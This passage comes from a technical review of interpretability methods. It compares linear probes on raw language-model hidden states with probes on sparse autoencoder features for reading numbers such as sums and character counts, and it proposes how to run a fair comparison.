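The probe now predicts 0.12 for every $v$ below 0.3. A second feature that points the opposite way can repair this. With two ReLU features, $v$ is an exact weighted sum again:

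$$v = 0.3 + \max(v - 0.3,\, 0) - \max(0.3 - v,\, 0)$$

The opposite pairs in Gemma Scope may work like this, since Sun and colleagues found that they reconstruct particular directions of the residual stream. When the researchers removed the space these features span and trained new SAEs, fewer features of this kind formed, so the pairs seem to reflect something in the model rather than a quirk of training. A probe on a few selected features would need both members of a pair.

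In the last case, the hidden state is $h = x + \varepsilon v u$, where $u$ is a direction, $\varepsilon$ is small, and $x$ is everything else, which lies in other directions and doesn't depend on $v$. A raw probe recovers $v$ perfectly with a weight of $1/\varepsilon$ along $u$. A ridge penalty penalizes such a large weight heavily, so a ridge probe may miss $v$ too. An SAE's constant term can account for the average of $v$. Ignoring the variation around that average adds $\varepsilon^2(v - 0.5)^2$ to the SAE's squared error, which is at most $\varepsilon^2/4$. If the penalty for one more active feature is larger than that, the training loss is lower without a feature for $v$. The remaining features are then unrelated to $v$, so the best prediction is always 0.5 and R² is $1 - \frac{1/12}{1/12} = 0$.

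### What ends up in the SAE error

An SAE can drop a number even if it accounts for almost all the variance in the hidden states. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B that account for 99.96% of it. A single direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, and the SAEs reproduce that direction almost exactly, but they miss 33% of the variance in the other directions. For standard SAEs with 64 active features, the share missed ranged from 12% to 33% across the models in the study. A sum stored in those other directions could be missing from the features without visibly lowering the total variance accounted for.

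Much of what SAEs miss can be predicted linearly from the hidden state. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps from the hidden state to the SAE error, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. On held-out tokens, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the SAE. They take this to mean that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The weak direction above is an extreme example. If an SAE ignores a direction, the error contains the hidden state's whole component along it, which a linear map predicts perfectly. The error from a threshold is harder to predict linearly. If the feature is zero when $v$ is below 0.3, the error equals $v$ below 0.3 and zero above, and the best linear prediction of it has an R² of only 0.31.

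If a small SAE loses a number, a wider one may lose it too. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that large and small SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens. In the middle layers, adding features while keeping the number of active ones fixed reduced the linearly predictable error but left the rest of the error roughly constant. Training on more relevant text may help more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller linearly predictable error on such text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did. The same might hold for an SAE trained on arithmetic.

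An SAE can also make features too small. According to the theory in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it shrinks features that share a dimension of the hidden state with others, and the more they share, the worse the shrinkage. In one of the paper's examples, true values of 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.2 and 0. A refitted probe can correct for uniform shrinkage, but no weight can recover a feature that is always zero.

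### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, provides the best evidence that real features divide up the range of a number. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to produce a newline when the next word would not fit, which requires counting the characters already on the line, but its input is a list of tokens without their lengths. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

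The layer 2 hidden states, averaged for each character count from 1 to 150, form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in these averages. A raw linear probe for the count, fitted after layer 1, has an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Unlike a circle, the curve has two separate ends, which helps explain why a linear probe can still do so well on it.

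They also looked for sparse features that vary with the count, using a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that works across several layers, so the result isn't strictly about SAEs. Ten features stood out, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At most counts, two neighbouring features are active, one rising as the other falls. A reconstruction from these ten features alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular spot.

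They fitted a logistic classifier as a third kind of probe, with one class for each of the 150 counts. Its typical error was five characters. This is consistent with the linear probe's R² of 0.985, which also implies a typical error of about five for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150. So the representation after layer 1 is quite imprecise, although a single character can decide whether a word fits. The model makes the representation more precise in the following layers.

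The curve also affects what the model writes. When the researchers deleted its main dimensions from one early layer, predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. They then altered the count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters so far. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count $c$:

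$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they made the swap only within the six dimensions of the curve. (They adjusted the token before the last one in the same way, to keep the two consistent.)

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why a curve is more useful to the model than a straight line. To predict when a line will end, the model has to compare the character count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the newline tokens. An attention head makes such comparisons with a dot product. If both numbers lay along single directions, the dot product would be proportional to count times width, which is large whenever both are large and doesn't measure the gap between them. On a curve, the head's weights can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger width. The product then peaks when the line is nearly full.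 Several heads with different offsets together give a fairly precise estimate of the characters left. A straight line would also need either a huge range of values or very small steps to hold 150 distinguishable counts.

The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt it. The string "@@" marks positions in files that list code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a newline. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted Haiku's prediction of the newline, while most of the 180 other two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect.

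The features helped the researchers find all this. They had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were fitting probes to quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Researchers can fit a raw probe only to a number they have already thought of. The first hint that the character count and the line width were separate quantities came from the features. From example texts, the researchers could tell only that dozens of features were vaguely related to newlines. The features' roles became clear when the researchers plotted them against known counts.

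The same behaviour may also occur in models other than Haiku. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, studied the question in models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines and found that its counting curve emerged at the same time as accurate predictions.

### Which quantities do features tile?

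Researchers call this division of a manifold among many features tiling. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* why training an SAE should encourage it. Two features could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The penalty is smaller if many features point to different parts of the circle and only one or two are active at a time. Because neighbouring features point in similar directions, the team could find circles by clustering the features of existing SAEs. In GPT-2, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in a ring.

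Some ordered quantities give less tidy results. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, position in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. They fitted raw probes to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. For the Gemma models, they also took the 20 Gemma Scope features that varied most with each quantity and plotted each feature's average activation at each value. They counted a feature as selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and as monotonic if it only rose or only fell.

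| Quantity | Raw probe, best held-out score | Selective features out of 20 (2B, 9B) | Monotonic features out of 20 (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | 53–57% accuracy | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Indentation, 0–5 | 94–95% accuracy | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row, 0–14 | 75–82% accuracy | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Order of magnitude, 0–8 | R² 0.54–0.69 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

Bassi and Tomar describe the tiling of bracket depth as clean. Some features detect depth 0, others peak at a particular depth, and one rises steadily with depth. For indentation and table rows the tiling is weaker, and the features mostly detect the value 0. They found no orderly family of features for orders of magnitude. They suggest that tiling is clean when the value can be read from the token itself and breaks down when it depends on the meaning of the text.

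Four quantities are too few to establish that rule, and the two ends of the table are less clear than they look. The average hidden states for bracket depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical in Gemma 2 2B, so much of the tidy structure may be the difference between depth 0 and the rest. The bracket probes were also at least 99% accurate on their training data, far above their held-out scores. For magnitude, the erratic activation plots are some evidence against tiling, but the lack of monotonic features isn't, since Haiku's counting features rise and fall too. A feature that follows the last digit of a number, or one of the waves that represent sums in Llama, would also look erratic when plotted against order of magnitude, so SAE features may still tile numbers in some other way.

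Years are a more encouraging case, because SAEs often split them in a way that would suit a linear probe. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the SAEs learned features for the decade and features for the last digit, which are active once every ten years. With ideal on/off features for ten decades and ten last digits, the weights 0, 10, …, 90 and 0, 1, …, 9 give every year of a century exactly. That takes 20 features, whereas one feature per year would take 100. If the model stores each digit on a circle, a linear probe on the raw hidden state reaches an R² of only 0.63 for the digit's value.

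Bhalla and colleagues distinguish tiling from capture, in which a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold and is active everywhere on it. The SAEs they studied did neither cleanly. The researchers rebuilt each manifold from a growing set of features, at each step adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the manifold's shape is spread over many partly redundant features, which they call dilution. Dilution could lower the R² of a probe limited to the top 16 features.

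### How many features does a number get?

If more features always allow finer tiles, a large SAE might spend most of its capacity on a few common quantities. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. They assume that hidden states are sums of separate patterns, that pattern $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and that an SAE with $n_i$ features for it has a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. Training then amounts to

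$$\min \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

An SAE needs only one feature to represent a yes/no pattern, and a second doesn't reduce the error. If all patterns were like this, an SAE with $N$ features would learn the $N$ most common ones. For a manifold, however, more features keep reducing the error. On a circle with one active feature at a time, the squared reconstruction error is 19% of the variance with four features, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24.

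For the general case, the researchers assumed that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each pattern falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, finer tiles soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of patterns the SAE learns grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an SAE 10,000 times larger learns only 1,000 times as many patterns. In a simulation where only the most common pattern was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features learned just 3 million patterns.

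A common quantity would then get very fine tiles, and an SAE probe could read it almost perfectly, since R² in the ideal case is $1 - 1/n^2$. A rarer quantity might get no features at all, like the weak direction.

Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave like this, because neither exponent is known. Some signs suggest they don't. When the researchers trained SAEs on rings and spheres with a varying radius, the SAEs did not tile them and the loss soon stopped falling. Real manifolds may well vary in radius too, as the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 do. And in Haiku, crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Some features did split in another way, though. Three covered the range from about 20 to 45 characters: one for all line widths, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

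### Training an SAE to keep what probes can read

Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward keeping a number readable. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, adds such a reward. The method starts from the predictions of a ridge probe. If the hidden states of $n$ examples form the rows of $H$, the predictions for a list of targets $y$ are $K_H\, y$, where

$$K_H = H\,(H^\top H + n\lambda I)^{-1} H^\top$$

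This is the ridge solution multiplied by $H$, with $n\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$ because Deshpande averages the squared error over the examples. The matrix $K_H$ does not depend on $y$, so it describes the best ridge probe for every possible target at once. The reconstructions $\hat{H}$ have a matrix of their own, and the distortion for a target is the change in the predictions after refitting:

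$$d(y) = \lVert K_H\, y - K_{\hat{H}}\, y \rVert^2$$

Deshpande proves that two SAEs can have equal reconstruction error and equal sparsity but different distortions for the same target. Two examples are enough to show this, with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and $\lambda = 0.5$. Reconstruction A changes (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Reconstruction B changes (0, 1) to (0, 1.5) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per example.

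In this set-up, the ridge probe's prediction for a hidden state of length $t$ is $t^2/(t^2+1)$ times its target. If the target is 1 for the first example and 0 for the second, a raw probe and a probe refitted on B both predict 0.5 for the first example. A probe refitted on A predicts 0.69, a distortion of 0.037. If the targets are swapped, A has no distortion and B has 0.037. The same construction works for every positive $\lambda$. Distortion measures how much predictions change, not whether they get worse, and here 0.69 is closer to the target than 0.5 is. Still, the example shows that reconstruction error and sparsity together are not enough to determine which probes an SAE will leave intact.

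The two measures also put very different prices on weak directions. Reconstruction error charges the SAE $\sigma^2$ for leaving out a direction, where $\sigma^2$ is the sum of squares along it. Distortion, averaged over all targets, charges

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

which can never exceed 1. With $n\lambda = 1$, leaving out directions with $\sigma^2$ of 100 and 10 costs 100 and 10 in reconstruction error, but 0.98 and 0.83 in distortion. The weaker direction now matters almost as much. It is still the cheaper one to drop, however. In a simplified setting where the SAE can keep only a fixed number of directions, Deshpande shows that the new term alone does not change which ones it keeps. Giving extra weight to particular targets can. On synthetic data, weighting one family of targets reduced the median distortion for new members of that family by 25%, with no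 loss of reconstruction quality. In principle, someone could protect sums in the same way, but the language-model experiments weighted all targets equally.

Those experiments used the hidden states after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 features, of which about 32 were active per token. The SAEs in each pair started from the same weights and trained on the same 100 million tokens, differing only in their loss. On held-out tokens, the new loss reduced distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% and slightly improved reconstruction. The reduction in distortion was averaged over arbitrary targets, not meaningful quantities such as numbers. The new SAEs did clearly better on 67% to 69% of a large set of random targets, and the ordinary ones did clearly better on 9% to 10%.

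The new loss did not improve every result. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. But on a test where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia 160M, another small model, probes for yes/no concepts did very slightly worse with the new loss when they used five selected features, and about the same when they used all the features or the whole reconstruction.

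## Which probe does better when both are tested on the same data?

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would predict a numerical result from a language model's hidden states and from their SAE features, and report an R² for each. The nearest equivalent is a study of proteins, where the SAE probe did slightly better. There is much more evidence on yes/no concepts in language models, and most of it favours probes on raw hidden states.

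### A regression on proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids much as text models predict words. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) used the model ESM2 to predict measured properties of mutated proteins, such as how brightly a variant of a fluorescent protein glows. They fitted one set of ridge probes to the activations at layer 24 and another to all 4,096 features of a TopK SAE for that layer, 128 of which are active at each position. They averaged each probe's inputs over the whole protein. The training sets had only 8, 24, 96 or 384 variants, the sizes of standard laboratory plates.

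The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the variants in exactly the right order and around 0 when the order is random. These are the averages over six datasets, with training variants chosen at random:

| Training variants | SAE probe | Raw probe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.287 | 0.265 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.387 |
| 96 | 0.585 | 0.553 |
| 384 | 0.668 | 0.662 |

The SAE probe's lead is small. On a single dataset with 24 training variants, repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.14. With 24 or 96 variants, more than half of the lead comes from the fluorescent protein, where the SAE probe scored 0.38 against 0.26 with 24 variants. With 384 variants, the raw probe does very slightly better across the other five datasets. Tsui and colleagues count the SAE probe as the best method in 67% of these comparisons, but several of those wins are ties or near-ties.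 It was best in 58% of all their tests, which include harder ones where the test proteins had mutations at new positions. Both probes did badly in the hardest test, where they were trained only on variants that work less well than the natural protein and tested on variants that work better.

A rank correlation also ignores errors of scale. If a probe predicted 79.8, 40.2, 61.5 and 18.5 for sums of 798, 402, 615 and 185, its rank correlation would be a perfect 1 and its R² about −3.7. The study therefore shows which probe orders proteins better, but comparing the probes by R² could give a different result.

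Two design choices may have helped the SAE. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each dataset, on evolutionary relatives of the protein in question, whereas most people who probe language models use an SAE trained on general text. They also averaged both the features and the activations over positions, and the averaged features can contain information that the averaged activations have lost. For example, a coordinate that is 1 at one position and −1 at another has an average of 0, the same as a coordinate that is 0 at both. A ReLU feature that copies the coordinate would be 1 and 0 in the first case, with an average of 0.5, and 0 at both positions in the second. An SAE doesn't have this advantage at a single token, such as the equals sign of an addition.

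### Step lengths, character counts and energies

The most striking numerical result for sparse features in text models comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026). In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, they predicted how many tokens one step of a worked solution to a maths problem contains. They compared ordinary SAE features, which describe one token at a time, with their own SAE, which describes a whole step. Its encoder is a small language model that reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and summarises them in a dense vector $h$. One more layer, $\text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$, turns $h$ into a sparse vector of the same length. The decoder then reconstructs the step from the sparse vector and the earlier text.

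The paper gives the typical error in tokens. Because its baseline always guesses the average length, the errors can be converted into an approximate R²:

| Input to the probe | Error, GSM8K | R² | Error, MATH-500 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average length) | 28.0 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Token-level SAE, last token | 29.1 | −0.07 | 31.6 | 0.10 |
| Token-level SAE, all tokens of the step | 25.8 | 0.15 | 30.3 | 0.17 |
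| Step-level dense vector (Qwen) | 22.7 | 0.34 | 30.4 | 0.17 |
| Step-level sparse vector (Qwen) | 2.1 | 0.994 | 1.9 | 0.997 |

The problems in MATH-500 are harder than the primary-school problems in GSM8K. The probes were small three-layer neural networks, so none of these figures is for a linear probe.

A probe on the token-level SAE features predicts the length hardly better than a guess. No raw probe was run on the same hidden states, so it is unclear whether the SAE lost the length or the hidden states never contained it in a usable form.

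The dense vector contains all the information in the sparse vector, because a single layer computes the sparse vector from the dense one. A network that reads the dense vector could in principle learn that layer. The large gap between the two scores therefore shows that the probe didn't find the length in the dense vector, but not how well a better probe would do. The near-perfect score on the sparse vector is also partly a result of where the lengths came from. Yang and colleagues took them from the steps that the decoder writes, and the decoder writes those steps from the sparse vector, so the sparse vector must contain most of the information that determines the length.

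Sinii and Balagansky's replication of the line-breaking study comes closer to testing both probes on the same data, because it examined raw probes and SAE features at the same layer. They wrapped 1,000 web documents to lines of up to 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break. They then fitted linear probes to predict this count from the raw hidden states at each layer of several open models. At the best layer, R² was 0.87 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.85 for Qwen3 8B, 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for GPT-2. If the counts are spread evenly between 0 and 150, an R² of 0.87 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters, three times the error in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

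GPT-2's low score fits its behaviour, since GPT-2 models put only 12% to 20% of line breaks in the right place. But the R² for Gemma 3 4B was only 0.49, although Gemma 3 models get 64% to 75% of line breaks right. Either the model uses a count that a linear probe reads badly, or it needs a less precise count than the probe's score suggests.

They took public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 at the layer where the raw probe did best, and ranked the features by how much their average activation changes with the count. Many of the top features are active over only a limited stretch of the line. One in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69. The peaks of the top 20 are spread over almost the whole line, which is the same kind of tiling as in Haiku. The automatic descriptions often missed the features' role, so a person who read only those labels might not have found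 them.

Sinii and Balagansky projected the average hidden state for each count onto the space spanned by the selected features' directions, but they did not fit a probe to the features. For Llama and Gemma, the projected curve was nearly identical to the original. The projection is a linear function of the hidden state, though, so any linear probe on it is a raw probe limited to those directions. The result would be the same even if the features were zero where they should be active. The close match does show that the top-ranked features span a part of the space that contains nearly all of the curve, because 20 random directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 0.5% of the curve's variance on average. Fitting a ridge probe to the selected features' activations at the same tokens would have completed the comparison.

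Other work has used correlations with single features. The earliest prominent case is from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, who gave Llama 3 70B simple decision games in text form in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). A standard theory of learning assigns each action $a$ in a situation $s$ a Q-value, the total reward to expect after taking it. After each move, the learner corrects the Q-value by a multiple of the temporal-difference error:

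$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The researchers found SAE features whose activation followed the Q-values and the errors, and interfering with these features made the model's choices worse. This was early evidence that a feature can track a quantity rather than just switch on and off, but it did not show whether a probe on raw hidden states would have tracked it better.

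Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, compared raw activations with SAE features using correlations, without fitting probes. They gave Qwen3 14B the positions of three masses joined by springs and had it forecast the third mass. They then searched for single hidden-state coordinates and single SAE features that correlate with physical quantities such as kinetic energy. Correlations were highest in the middle layers, and the SAE features showed "no notable advantage" over the raw coordinates.

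These SAEs were small, with only two features per raw coordinate, compared with at least seven in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2B model. Song and colleagues had also expected little from them, arguing that even a small reconstruction error can change a forecast made of exact digits, and that the model may already keep physical quantities in fairly separate coordinates. A single coordinate is a weak baseline for raw activations, so a tie with it is not encouraging for the SAE. The sample for total energy is also small, because energy is conserved and each trajectory has only one value of it. The 20 successful forecasts in the analysis therefore supply only 20 different values, however many time steps each one has.

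### Yes/no concepts on 113 datasets

For yes/no concepts, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who can already train classifiers on raw hidden states, using methods such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, they picked the raw method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. SAE probes counted as helpful only if the method chosen the second time scored higher on the test data.

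This is a stricter rule than counting how often an SAE probe comes first. If six methods were equally good, each would come first on about 19 of the 113 datasets by chance. A researcher who looked only at those 19 would see an advantage that no one could have used, because no one could have predicted it from the validation data.

The team also tested four conditions in which the SAE's training on billions of tokens should help most: very small training sets, training sets with far more examples of one class than the other, training sets with wrong labels, and test data that differ systematically from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them.

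On some datasets, scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that neither probe can have much of an advantage. In one set of results, all nine scores for a spam dataset lie between 0.995 and 0.999, while those for a hate speech dataset range from 0.61 to 0.81. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. An average over datasets includes both kinds of dataset.

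In an earlier blog post, from 2024, members of the same team reported that SAE probes beat raw probes when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. That advantage disappeared when they used the stronger set of raw methods and the stricter rule. SAE probes also appeared to do better when they combined the features of all the tokens in a text while the raw probes read only the last token. Most of that gain disappeared once the raw probes could also use all the tokens. The protein result therefore needs some caution, because averaging over positions may have favoured the SAE in a subtler way.

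### Prompts from new sources

A probe that does well on data like its training data may fail on data from other sources. SAE features might help, because a feature for a general concept should be active wherever the concept appears. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in user prompts, and some of the test prompts came from sources not in the training data.

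Raw probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and new sources. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes on around 20 features could, and they also did well on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they were clearly worse on new sources. Probes on the SAE reconstruction also did worse than raw probes on new sources.

The reconstruction result is the most informative of these because a probe on the reconstruction can use every active feature, so a limit on the number of features can't explain why it does worse than the raw probe. The most likely explanation is that the SAE error contains some of the information a raw probe uses to recognise harmful intent. When the team trained the SAEs further on chat data, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

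*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports a less one-sided result for a different concept, whether a question is answerable. The researchers fitted a slope and a constant to one SAE feature at a time, and also fitted probes to small groups of features. Raw probes did better on the kind of questions they were trained on. On other datasets, both kinds of probe were erratic, and neither was reliably better. The researchers trained the raw probes ten times, each on a different random training set, because two raw probes can score the same on familiar data and very differently elsewhere. Comparing an SAE feature with only one raw probe could therefore make the feature look much better or worse than it is.

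### When only a few inputs are allowed

SAE features have the clearest advantage when a probe may use only a few inputs. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents RAGLens, which detects statements that a model makes up when it is supposed to answer from documents. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the SAE features with coordinates of Llama 2 7B's hidden states and varied the number of inputs the detector could select. The two versions did about equally well with many inputs, but the hidden-state version lost accuracy faster as the number fell, especially on two datasets that each cover a single task.

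This shows only that SAE features are a better set of axes than the raw coordinates. A raw probe can combine all the coordinates into a single number, $w \cdot h$, which can then be a detector's only input. The raw probe therefore does best if the sole aim is to use as few inputs as possible, but SAE features are preferable if a person also has to understand each input.

A common explanation for SAEs' weak results elsewhere is that they learn the model's concepts while researchers test human ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data whose true features are known. Its standard dataset mixes 16,384 features, most of them in a hierarchy, into 768-dimensional vectors whose lengths match those in a small language model, Pythia 160M. The benchmark pairs each SAE feature with the true feature that matches it best and measures how reliably one is active when the other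 is. Supervised probes still identify the true features better than the SAEs do. Every true feature in this data has its own direction and is usually zero, which fits the assumptions behind SAEs, so a mismatch of concepts can't be the whole explanation.

Defenders of SAEs have replied that comparing probe performance is the wrong way to judge them. One writer in the discussion of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, argued that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only to discover features without labels, but still counted them as bad news for practical uses. The Haiku study supports the first point, since features gave its researchers the first hint of what to probe for.

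A second reply in the same discussion is that using one layer for every task is unfair. A model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at another. A probe limited to a few SAE features performs badly at the wrong layer, while a raw probe can compensate by combining many directions. This objection applies to probes with few features and is weaker against the reconstruction result, which has no such limit.

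### From yes/no to numbers

SAE reconstruction error should matter more for numbers than for yes/no concepts. Suppose the error adds random noise to the quantity a raw probe reads. If "yes" and "no" lie at 1 and −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the probe gets only about one example in 2,300 wrong. Now suppose the quantity is a sum spread evenly from 0 to 999 and rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The same noise reduces R² to 0.91 and causes a typical error of 87 in the original units, so an SAE that is good enough for classification could still be too inaccurate for reading an exact sum.

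Results for raw linear probes on yes/no concepts may transfer less well to numbers. Separating two classes takes only one direction, and raw probes evidently find it. For a number stored on a curve, an SAE probe could beat a raw linear probe by a wide margin because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. Kantamneni and colleagues also used nonlinear methods on the raw hidden states. A numerical comparison should do the same, or train both probes to predict the number's sine and cosine, because otherwise it would measure the benefit of having any nonlinear step.

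A limit on the number of features also affects R² and exact accuracy differently. If an SAE had one feature for each hundreds digit, a probe on those ten features would reach an R² of 0.99 for numbers from 0 to 999, as the ten arcs of the circle did, but it would give the exact number only once in 100 times. With thirty features, ten for each digit, the probe would get every number exactly right. Reporting only R² could therefore make ten features look nearly sufficient, even though the probe would get 99% of the numbers wrong.

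Selecting features also takes more thought. Ranking them by their correlation with the number works for a feature that rises steadily with it, but works poorly when each feature responds to a different part of the range. If ten features each cover a tenth of the range, the one at the top end has a correlation of 0.52 with the number, and one next to the middle has a correlation of 0.06. The four highest-ranked features would be the two at each end of the range. A probe on those four would give the same prediction for everything in the middle 60% of the range, yet its R² would still be 0.78. Ranking features by how much their average activation varies with the number, as Sinii and Balagansky did, also finds those that peak in the middle.

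### What a fair numerical comparison holds fixed

For the sums in Gemma 2 2B, both probes should read the same layer at the same token, such as the equals sign after layer 12, and the SAE should be trained for that layer. The probes should also have the same target and the same training, validation and test examples. If researchers choose the layer by score, they need to use the same method for both probes and only validation data. Because part of the case for SAE features is that they may help when training sets are small, the comparison should cover several training-set sizes, from a few dozen additions to several thousand, with several random draws at each size.

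The two probes should not share a ridge penalty, however. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the inputs. If every input is multiplied by $c$, a probe can make the same predictions with weights $c$ times smaller, so the penalty for those predictions falls by a factor of $c^2$:

$$\lambda \lVert w / c \rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda}{c^2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

If the features are ten times as large as the raw coordinates, the same $\lambda$ is a penalty 100 times weaker for the feature probe. Using one value for both could therefore make one probe overfit and the other underfit. A fair comparison tunes each probe's penalty on the validation data, over an equally wide range, and handles any rescaling of the inputs the same way for both.

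One comparison should use all the SAE features and all the raw coordinates, to test which form of the hidden state is easier to read. A second should limit each side to the same number of inputs, such as 16. Sixteen raw coordinates would be too weak a baseline, so the raw side should also be tested with the top 16 principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. The first comparison should include the reconstruction probe. If it does about as well as the raw probe, a poor result for the 16 features comes from how they were selected rather than from the SAE's error.

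All feature selection has to use only the training examples. With 100 additions and 16,384 features unrelated to the sum, the strongest correlation between a feature and the sum would typically be about 0.4 by chance. If a researcher selected features on the full dataset and split it afterwards, some of these chance correlations would inflate the test score.

An experiment needs a random dictionary to separate what an SAE has learned from the effects of its size and its nonlinear step. A random dictionary is an encoder with random directions that has the same number of features as the SAE and the same number active at a time. If a probe does as well on the random features as on the SAE's features, the SAE's training did not help the probe read the number. This control is especially important for arithmetic. When every prompt has the form "327+471=", only the operands make the hidden states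 at the equals sign differ, so even random features will respond to the numbers.

*TRAIL-UKB* (2026), an SAE study of a transformer that models the course of diseases, includes a control of this type. Random directions left 67% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, compared with 7.5% for a dictionary learned by another method and 0.2% for the SAE. The paper notes that a high reconstruction error doesn't prove that the individual features are uninformative. In a test on sums, the random dictionary should therefore be judged by its R² for the sum, even if it reconstructs the hidden state badly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a milder control in its probing tests, picking features at random from the trained SAE, which checks the feature selection rather than the SAE's training.

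Results from one SAE may also not hold for another. *Massive Activations* compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. In five of its ten models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no close match in a second SAE. A probe on features chosen for their effect could therefore look quite different between SAEs. The problem was much smaller in the Gemma 2 models, where about nine in ten of the top features had a match.

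The SAE with the best reconstruction is not necessarily the right one to use. Deshpande proves that losses for a particular target can differ even when reconstruction error is equal. *Massive Activations* cites work in which rescaling the hidden states to equal variance in every direction before training made reconstructions worse but improved probes that use only a few features. An SAE for reading sums should therefore be chosen by validation scores on sums, and as much effort should go into tuning the raw probe.

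## How does the choice of layer change the result?

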